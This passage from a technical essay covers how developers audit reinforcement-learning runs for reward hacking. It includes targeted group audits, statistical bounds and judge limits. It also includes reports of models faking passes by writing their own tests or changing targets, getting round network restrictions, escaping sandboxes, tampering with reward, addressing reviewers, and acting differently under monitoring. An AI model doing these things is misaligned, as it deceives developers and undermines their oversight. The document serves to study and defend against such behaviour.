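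| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 | 4 | 3.35 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.75 | 8 | 1.94 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 | 12 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The hacks in a group with four passes have the same total advantage as those in a group with twelve. Reversing that advantage takes four audits in the first group and twelve in the second, so each audit reverses three times as much advantage in the first group.

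Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passes. The budget is a fixed share of the batch's passes. Suppose four groups have 2, 3, 5 and 10 passes, and the budget is 33% of the 20 passes, or 6.6 audits. The developer audits the groups with 2 and 3 passes, which leaves 1.6 audits. The group with 5 passes needs more than that, so the developer audits it with probability 1.6/5, or 32%. The group with 10 passes gets no audits.

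An audit budget of one third can work when the deterrence threshold is one half because the audit rate is 100% in the groups where hacking gains the most reward and zero in those where it gains the least.

The researchers prove that this order leaves hacks with the lowest expected total advantage of any plan that audits whole groups, chooses them only by their number of passes and uses a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an audit is worth no more in a group with more passes than in one with fewer. Problems with few passes are usually hard, and a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be a hack, but the assumption could fail if groups with few passes contained mostly honest solutions and groups with many passes contained mostly hacks. In the first five steps of training, 55% to 63% of the targeted audits caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when groups were audited in random order.

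Counting passes requires no extra scoring because the signal used during training has already scored every rollout, but routing by uncertainty also requires an estimate of where that signal may be wrong.

### The two coding environments

Li and colleagues borrowed both test environments from other researchers. In the LeetCode environment, the policy writes solutions to programming problems. The cheap signal runs the problem's tests, but if a response defines its own run_tests function, the grader runs that instead. A response can therefore pass by supplying a test that accepts anything. The expensive check always runs the real tests.

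In Countdown-Code, the policy gets some numbers and a target and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target. It writes a solution file, which also states the target, and a test file. If the policy is asked to make 24 from 3, 4 and 5, it might write 3 × 4 + 5 and change the stated target to 17. The simpler check accepts this, but the more thorough check rejects it because it compares the expression with the original numbers and target.

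| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
| Parameters trained | A small added set | All |
| Responses per step | 16 prompts × 16 | 32 prompts × 8 |
| Reward for a pass / failure / caught hack | 3.5 / 0.5 / −2.5 | 1.2 / 0.2 / −0.8 |
| Share of passes audited | 33% | 28% |
| Hacks at the start | 24.2% of rollouts | 25.4% of rollouts |

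Each run started from a model that had already begun to hack during ordinary training, and lasted 40 steps. The researchers ran the expensive check on every rollout to measure the results, but only the verdicts on audited rollouts affected the reward.

### Targeted audits against random ones

These are the LeetCode results. Late hacking is the share of hacks among all rollouts in the last ten steps:

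| Method | Late hacking in each run | Average audits per run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.1%, 0.0%, 0.2% | 1,353 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36.3%, 51.7%, 45.0% | 2,575 |
| Single passes at random | 45.6%, 49.9%, 55.8% | About 2,650 |
| No audits | 53.4% (one run) | 0 |

All the audited runs used the same penalty and budget rule. Targeted auditing nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps. It also used about half as many audits, because the budget is a share of passes, and the number of passes fell as hacks disappeared. At half an hour each, 1,353 audits would take an expert 676 hours, compared with 5,120 hours to judge every rollout.

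The difference carried over to held-out problems, where 49% to 62% of responses were hacks after random-order auditing, compared with at most 0.3% after targeted auditing and 14.9% at the start. The share of correct answers was about the same after both kinds of auditing, so the random-order policies were evidently hacking mostly on problems they would otherwise have failed.

Counting only hacks that fail the real tests understates how often the policy defined its own test function. After random-order auditing, 84% to 95% of late responses did so, including nearly all the correct ones. On the easiest third of one set of held-out problems, 98.6% of responses defined one, but only 1.9% counted as hacks because most of the solutions were correct. A developer who tested this policy on easy problems might well conclude that it had not learned to hack.

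In Countdown-Code, a single run with groups in random order ended with 50.1% late hacking after 2,368 audits. The matching targeted run ended with 0.1% after 1,403 audits, and its policy solved 5.3 percentage points more of the held-out problems.

Targeting audits did not help when a caught hack earned no more than a failure. At every step of another set of LeetCode runs, the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes. When caught hacks earned 0.5, late hacking was 46.4%, slightly worse than the 42.5% from auditing eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, the same rule reduced late hacking to 0.04%.

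Auditing every pass did not reliably prevent hacking when caught hacks still received a reward of 0.5. Late hacking was 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three runs with this milder reward, and zero in three runs with the reflected penalty. This agrees with the deterrence arithmetic.

### How small the budget can be

With a budget of 20% of passes, targeted auditing still kept late hacking to 0.1% and 0.3% in the two LeetCode runs. With a budget of 10%, late hacking was 40.2% and 45.0%, because too few groups were audited for their reversed advantages to outweigh the reinforcement of hacks elsewhere.

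The 10% audit budget failed, and it saved almost no audits compared with the 20% budget. One of the runs at 10% used 801 audits, close to what the successful runs at 20% used, because hacking kept the number of passes high. A developer whose audits are not reducing hacks should therefore consider raising the budget early, since a higher rate may add few audits in total.

Raising the penalty to −11.5 at the 10% budget reduced hacking only temporarily. Hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, rose to 10.2% by the last five steps, and reached 44.9% within ten steps when the researchers continued the run with a fresh optimizer.

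Strengthening the correction after the division by the standard deviation, where the cap no longer applies, did work at 10%. The researchers multiplied the change in each audited group's advantages by 3.1. Late hacking fell to 0.04% with 456 audits, or 228 expert hours at half an hour each. This is the most efficient result in the study, but it comes from a single run.

The timing of the audits also matters. A 20% budget was enough for runs that began from step 80 of the unaudited training. In a pilot that began from step 120, the same budget and method left late hacking at 31.3%. Hacking had probably spread by then to groups with many passes, which targeted auditing reaches last. Hacks also shifted toward these groups when caught hacks received the same reward as failures. The proportion of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the groups with the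 fewest passes no longer contained more hacks than random groups.

### Predicting whether a plan will work

Li and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome of each run from its starting model. They sampled responses to about 1,000 prompts, simulated the audit plan on them and added up the advantages left on hacks. They predicted late hacking below 2% if the sum was negative and at least 10% if it was positive.

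The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs. The researchers recorded 16 of the predictions before the runs began, and 13 of those were right. The three runs they got wrong ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%. The remaining three misses came from the experiments with a penalty of −11.5, where training is harder to predict from a single moment.

The sign of the hacks' total advantage was a more useful guide to late hacking than its size. One alternative plan, which audited only part of each group, gave hacks a lower total advantage than targeted auditing did, but had more late hacking in the pilot from step 120 (47.8% versus 31.3%). The researchers suspect noise, because auditing part of a group leaves to chance which of several similar hacks is penalized, but examining single training steps did not establish the cause.

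A project with a costly check would struggle to run enough checks for this forecast. One panel of 1,000 Countdown-Code groups contained 5,250 passes to verify, nearly four times the number of audits in a whole targeted run. A much smaller panel might be enough when the sum is far from zero, but nobody has tested how small it can be. The researchers also did not compare the forecast with a simple rule, such as predicting that every targeted plan will work and every random one will fail.

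### Unbiased audits and their noise

Targeted auditing gives a deliberately lopsided picture of the batch, since groups with many passes may never get an audit. Random audits with inverse-propensity weighting, which divides the correction for each caught hack by the audit probability, avoid this. If a fully audited hack would receive c, a hack caught at audit rate p receives

a + (c − a)/p

Its average reward is then

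(1 − p)a + p[a + (c − a)/p] = c

which is what it would receive if the developer audited everything. In Countdown-Code, with a = 1.2, c = −0.8 and p = 0.28, a caught hack receives 1.2 − 2/0.28, or about −5.9.

If the advantage is just a response's reward minus the group's mean, it is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average is also correct. The update is then unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the update a full audit would give.

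Dividing by the standard deviation destroys this property because it caps the large penalty that was supposed to make up for the missed hacks. Li and colleagues work through a Countdown-Code group with four hacks and four failures. If the audits catch one hack, its advantage is −2.42, close to the limit of −2.47 for eight responses, while each uncaught hack still gets +0.59. Their measure of the overall push toward hacks averages +0.016 with inverse-propensity weighting, compared with −0.468 for a full audit and +0.468 for none. The weighting cancels the push toward hacking but does not reverse it as a full audit does. In training, adding the division raised late hacking from 0.8% to 19.1%.

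Without the division, inverse-propensity weighting kept late hacking below 1% in all three Countdown-Code runs, but their solve rates ended 6 to 12 percentage points below those of targeted auditing.

The rewards were very noisy because each hack received either 1.2 or −5.9, depending on chance. Their standard deviation was 3.2, while the difference between passing and failing was only 1. The average reward is correct over many batches, but the policy is updated after each batch.

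Unfinished answers explain part of the lost accuracy. With inverse-propensity weighting, 3.3% to 13.9% of held-out answers were cut off at the length limit, compared with 0.2% to 1.6% with targeted auditing. But targeted auditing was also 4.5 to 5.9 points more accurate among the answers that both sets of policies finished in a readable form, and doubling the length limit for the cut-off answers made almost none of them correct.

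Projected audit correction, from Moya and colleagues, uses a similar weighted estimate and did worse, with late hacking of 64.8% in one Countdown-Code run. This result comes from an adaptation that lacks the original method's guarantees, because the original collapsed the policy within a single step.

### Correcting whole groups, and the case for auditing more passes

*Audit the group, not the patch*, a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), proposed a way to keep the correction unbiased despite the division. As Li and colleagues describe it, the developer audits whole groups at random, computes their normalized advantages with and without the audit, and divides the difference by the audit probability. The large multiplier is then applied after normalization, so the cap can't reduce it.

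In the earlier example of four hacks and twelve failures, a full audit would change each hack's advantage from +1.68 to −1.68, a difference of −3.35. With a 33% chance of an audit, dividing that difference by 0.33 gives −10.16, so each hack gets −8.49 if the audit happens and +1.68 if it doesn't. The average is −1.68, the same as with a full audit. But training reinforces the hacks two thirds of the time and otherwise pushes against them five times as hard as a full audit would. Targeted auditing gives −1.68 every time it reaches such a group.

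Sakib and colleagues measured how well such corrections estimate the full test suite's signal on a fixed collection of attempts by coding agents, without training a policy. To reduce the estimate's variance, they recommend aiming audits at groups with more passes, the opposite of the order that worked in training. The recommendations differ because estimating the whole update accurately requires auditing where the cheap signal's errors add the most uncertainty, whereas the way to suppress hacks quickly is to audit where each uncaught hack gets the strongest reinforcement.

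Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in the data. When Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance on their own Countdown-Code data, the probabilities fell as the number of passes rose.

In LeetCode, the whole-group correction with equal audit probabilities did about as well as targeted auditing, with late hacking of 0.1%, 3.4% and 0.2%. In Countdown-Code, it also reduced hacking to between 0.4% and 2.2%, but its policies' solve rates on held-out problems were 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points lower than those from targeted auditing.

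The researchers ran two further tests to find out why. A full audit, which has the same average update as the whole-group correction but none of its randomness, came within about two points of targeted auditing in all three runs, so the average update was not the cause. In one run, using the audit probabilities that fell as the number of passes rose recovered 6.8 points and came within 1.2 points of targeted auditing. Noise and poor allocation of audits therefore caused most of the loss, though the researchers could not say which part of the noise was responsible. Choosing those probabilities took 5,250 extra verdicts, which the run's count of 1,498 audits does not include.

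Better selection could in principle save many more audits. In one Countdown-Code run, the researchers used the true verdicts to choose the groups with the largest corrective advantage gap, the measure behind CARE. This matched targeted auditing with 648 audits instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups that had nothing to correct. A developer can't do this directly, because it requires the verdicts that the audits are meant to supply.

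### How far the results reach

All of this evidence comes from small models and runs of 40 steps. As in the digit task, one kind of hack dominated in each of the two environments, so penalizing one instance discouraged the others. It is unclear whether hacking would return in a longer run, or whether a larger model would switch to a subtler hack. Several of the most useful findings, including the success with 456 audits, each come from a single run.

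The researchers also had to simulate scarcity by limiting the number of audits, because a computer could verify every rollout in both environments. If the check were slow, targeted auditing would reduce the number of verdicts, but each step would still have to wait for them.

A human expert or a language model would also make mistakes, and each mistake does more harm when audits target groups with few passes. If one response solves a hard problem correctly and the other 15 fail, its advantage is +3.75. If an auditor wrongly flags it as a hack, the reflected penalty changes that to −3.75. If this happens to one in ten such correct solutions, their average advantage falls to +3.0.

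Missed hacks are probably the greater danger. Suppose the auditor examines all four hacks in the earlier group, catches three and approves one. The approved hack's advantage rises from +1.68 to +2.25, because the penalties on the other three lower the group's average. A fallible audit therefore reinforces the hacks it misses more strongly than no audit would.

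## Keeping the expensive check out of the reward

When audits change the reward, training favors whatever the auditor misses. A developer can avoid this by running the same audits without letting the verdicts affect any reward. People then use the results to decide when to stop a run, which checkpoint to keep, or which training environment to repair.

The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from the verdicts. Suppose experts recognize nine in ten of a policy's hacks and always miss the remaining kind. These figures are invented:

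| | Hacks experts catch | Hacks experts miss | Rate the audit finds | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 9% | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Later, verdicts in the reward | 0% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Later, verdicts held out | 18% | 2% | 18% | 20% |

Putting the verdicts in the reward produces a better policy here than holding them out, but the audit can then no longer measure what is wrong with the policy. If the developer holds them out, the audit can still show that something needs fixing.

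Fixing the environment can work better than penalizing hacks. In the LeetCode environment, responses could pass by defining their own test function. A penalty affects only the hacks that auditors catch, whereas a grader that always runs the real tests removes the reward for every hack of this kind. A judge that scores confident prose too highly is harder to fix.

Keeping the check out of the reward reduces the optimization pressure on it but doesn't eliminate that pressure. Using the audit to choose one of 20 checkpoints passes at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information from the audit to the final model. The 1,353 yes-or-no verdicts in an average targeted LeetCode run could pass up to 1,353 bits.

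### What a clean audit rules out

If a policy breaks a rule in a fraction r of its responses, the chance that n random audits find no violation is (1 − r)^n. With 300 audits and a rate of 1%, that chance is 4.9%, so 300 clean audits rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit is about 3/n. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits, or 1,500 expert hours at half an hour each.

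A single violation among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every violation. If experts miss half of them at random, the true rate could still be up to 2% after a clean audit of 300. The limit applies only to responses like those sampled, so audits aimed at suspicious groups can't provide a limit for responses overall.

KL divergence is a poor guide to when to stop a run, so a developer may want to use the expensive check for this too. Large declines take far fewer verdicts to detect than small ones. A standard test needs about 80 verdicts on each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, it needs about 1,100 on each, which would take experts 1,100 hours in total.

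Models also sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

### Choosing among checkpoints

Comparing many checkpoints gives chance more opportunities to mislead. Hoeffding's inequality provides a margin that holds for all of them at once, whatever their true pass rates:

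margin = √(log(2N/δ) / (2n))

Here N is the number of checkpoints, n the number of verdicts on each, and δ the accepted chance that at least one estimate falls outside the margin. With 20 checkpoints, 300 verdicts on each and δ = 0.05, the margin is 10.6 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a single checkpoint. If all the estimates fall within the margin, the checkpoint with the best audit score can still be up to 21 points worse than the true best.

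The formula is cautious. If pass rates are near 90%, a normal approximation with the same allowance for 20 comparisons gives a margin of about 5 points. But even the typical error is noticeable. If all 20 checkpoints have a true pass rate of 80%, the highest audit score will average about 84%. Auditing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh responses before reporting its score corrects for this winner's curse.

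Auditing 20 checkpoints this way takes 6,000 verdicts, or 3,000 expert hours, which is more than half the expert time needed to judge all 10,240 rollouts in the run. Using the same number of verdicts on five checkpoints reduces the margin to 4.7 points. A developer with a small label budget should probably first use the cheap signal or the training schedule to choose a few checkpoints to audit.

### When the same audit set is used repeatedly

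The margin assumes that the audit results didn't influence which checkpoints exist. Suppose a developer works in ten rounds, each time picking the best of 20 checkpoints on the same 300 prompts and continuing training from it. The audit results could have led to any of 20^10 final models, and counting them all raises the margin to 23.7 points. With new prompts in every round, only the 200 checkpoints need to be counted, and the margin is 12.2 points.

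New prompts add little cost if an expert has to read every response anyway. Reusing prompts is more tempting when each one needs an expensive reference answer or test suite that a computer can then use to check responses for free.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove a related limit. In their setting, an agent earns reward when its prediction loss falls on a sealed audit, a fixed set of test items that it cannot choose, alter or inspect, and loses the same amount of reward when the loss rises again. If the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.6, 1.9 and 1.5, the rewards are +0.4, −0.3 and +0.4. Their sum is 0.5, which equals the improvement from start to finish. If increases in loss were not penalized, the total would be 0.8, and the agent could collect reward forever by forgetting and relearning the same thing.

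With a finite audit set, the apparent improvement can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between the audit score and the true score for any model the agent might reach. This limit does not grow with the length of training, because improvement depends only on the first and last scores. For 20 fixed checkpoints with 300 verdicts each, the limit is the same 21 points as before. But if a model can memorize the audit set, Δ becomes too large for the limit to be useful. In one experiment, training a model directly on a set of 24 items lowered its loss on them by 2.39 but raised its loss on fresh items by 1.50.

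A model can overfit an audit set without access to its contents. In experiments on small grid puzzles, an automated attacker saw only a score for each change it proposed to a model. It received 8,000 scores from a set of 200 items, and the researchers compared several ways of releasing them. The 2Δ limit was 1.64:

| What the attacker receives | Average overstatement of progress | Runs above the limit |
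|---|---|---|
| The exact score on the same items every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| A score on a new subsample every time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| A new score only when it clearly beats the previous best ("ladder") | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| A rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score, once | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Subsampling kept the attack within the limit, but an overstatement of 1.37 is still large. The other three methods stopped the attack by giving out less information, so an honest developer also learns less. A larger audit set also helped. The attack succeeded in every run with up to 800 items and in none with 3,200 or more.

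A person choosing among 20 checkpoints makes far fewer than 8,000 queries, and the attack stayed below the limit on the full-size puzzles. But an automated search over training settings could make 8,000 queries, so it should not have unrestricted access to the final audit.

### Correcting a cheap average with a few verdicts

A developer can get more from each verdict by combining it with cheap scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to do this without assuming anything about the quality of the cheap scores. The basic estimate is

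cheap average on a large sample + average of (expensive − cheap) on the audited sample

Suppose the cheap signal accepts 82% of 10,000 responses. On a separate random sample of 300, the cheap signal accepts 81% and experts accept 70%. The signal therefore overestimates the expert acceptance rate by about 11 points, so the corrected estimate is 82 − 11 = 71%. This estimate is right on average even if the policy has learned to hack the signal, because the audited sample measures the signal's bias on this policy. The developer has to measure the bias again for each new checkpoint.

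If the cheap signal is poor, the correction can add more noise than it removes. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every cheap score by a weight λ. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a well-chosen λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the expert verdicts alone.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the cheap and expensive scores across responses. With the best λ and an unlimited supply of cheap scores, each expensive verdict is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) verdicts used alone. At a correlation of 0.5, 300 verdicts are worth 400, and at 0.9 they are worth about 1,580.

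Reward hacking eliminates this saving in audits. After plain GRPO on the digit-replacement task, the cheap signal accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. A signal that accepts nearly everything has almost no correlation with correctness, so it would not reduce the number of audits needed. The cheap scores used for measurement should therefore come from a different judge than the one that supplied the reward.

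### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on this saving in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If scores are yes-or-no and the judge agrees with the true verdict no more often than the model it grades is right, ρ² is at most one half. The judge's scores can then at best halve the number of expensive verdicts needed for the same precision. No other unbiased method that uses the same random samples can do better.

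Take a model that is right 90% of the time and a judge that agrees with the expert on 90% of its responses. The saving depends on which mistakes the judge makes:

| Judge's mistakes, as a share of all responses | ρ² | What 300 verdicts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrongly accepted (it accepts everything) | 0 | 300 |
| 5% wrongly accepted, 5% wrongly rejected | 0.20 | 374 |
| 10% wrongly rejected | 0.44 | 540 |

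A 90% agreement rate might look impressive in a report, yet the judge in the first row has no information to offer.

Without correction, a weak judge can even rank checkpoints in reverse. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades two checkpoints by comparing their answers with its own. Both checkpoints answer those 80 questions correctly. Of the other 20, the first gets 5 right and the second gets 15 right, so their true scores are 85 and 95. On those 20 questions, the judge marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so it gives the checkpoints 95 and 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs on yes-or-no questions when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does.

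Savings in practice were usually smaller than the theoretical limit. On a multiple-choice exam and a chat benchmark, the best possible savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, but it stayed below two when the judge graded a stronger model. Earlier applications of the method rarely increased the value of the verdicts by more than 50%.

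The limit doesn't apply where checking is much easier than doing the task, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises from two to four. A reward model trained on expert verdicts could be such a judge in a narrow domain. But for a new model that may be better than any available judge, most of the evidence about its quality still has to come from the expensive check.

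### Turning one audit into a test for many attempts

Each failure confirmed by a code audit can become a test for the other attempts. One task required compressed output to be smaller than a baseline, and the official test compared only the lengths. One attempt passed by cutting off the end of the compressed data, which made it unreadable. A new test that decompresses the output would catch every attempt that used this trick.

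The auditor in *TestJack* is a GPT-5.5 agent given the task description, the attempt and a reference solution. Each new test must check something the description requires, pass on the reference solution and fail on the attempt. A second agent then rejects tests for behavior the description doesn't require.

The full procedure audited all 4,487 attempts that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks and refuted 34.4% of them. The share refuted ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon. Counting the refuted attempts as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

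On three of the benchmarks, the researchers tried the cheaper version, which ran at most three rounds of auditing per task and shared every new test across attempts. It cost $4,037, or 15.4% as much as auditing every attempt, and caught 72.4% of the attempts that the full procedure had refuted. Tests written before the auditor had seen any attempts caught only 13.4%. A developer therefore has to examine what the policy writes, because tests based on the task alone miss most of the failures.

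The shared tests also refuted many attempts that the full procedure had accepted. Only 49.2% of their 1,863 refutations matched the full procedure's verdict. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions, which leave room for reasonable choices that a test written for another attempt may penalize. They did not have the second agent review each shared test again for every attempt it refuted. Such tests are useful for deciding which attempts a person should read, but using them directly as a reward could penalize hundreds of acceptable solutions. They also rarely caught defects of a different kind from the one that prompted them, so failures unique to unaudited attempts could go undetected.

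If the developer adds the new tests to the reward, the policy can learn to get around them too. The developer would then need new audits to find out whether it has.

### What developers review during training

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several accounts of such reviews. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the reinforcement learning run. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated how surprising or concerning the behavior was. Researchers read the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

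The most notable finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it skip the assigned work. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. A random audit of 300 episodes would have had an 86% chance of missing every attempt, and auditors would need to read about 6,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one. Expert reading alone is too slow for behavior this rare. But Opus 4.6 selected what people looked at, so they could have missed a hack that it classified as ordinary.

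Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how monitoring led the company to change its training. In February, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these behaviors, and changed the environments responsible.

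By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as hackable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It put each flagged environment back into use only after a repair.

To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as severe. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious misbehavior. The experiment didn't measure how much the repairs improved the released models, and Anthropic only suspects that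 the repairs prevented worse incidents.

Some evidence stays useful only if it is kept out of the reward. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because doing so might teach the model to hide its real reasoning. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's reasoning texts to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If the exposed texts were spread evenly, a random sample of 100 reward inputs would have contained about eight of them, so a small audit could have revealed the problem if someone had known to look for it.

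Larger searches are possible if a check that uses little compute first narrows down the transcripts. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Because it searched for one kind of behavior, it reveals little about hacks that need no internet connection.

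Monitoring can also interrupt a run. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has introduced tools designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the run automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, then modified it for use in training so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

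These measures all depend on people acting on what the monitoring finds. Anthropic discovered that some of its human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, and models continued to train in those environments. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.
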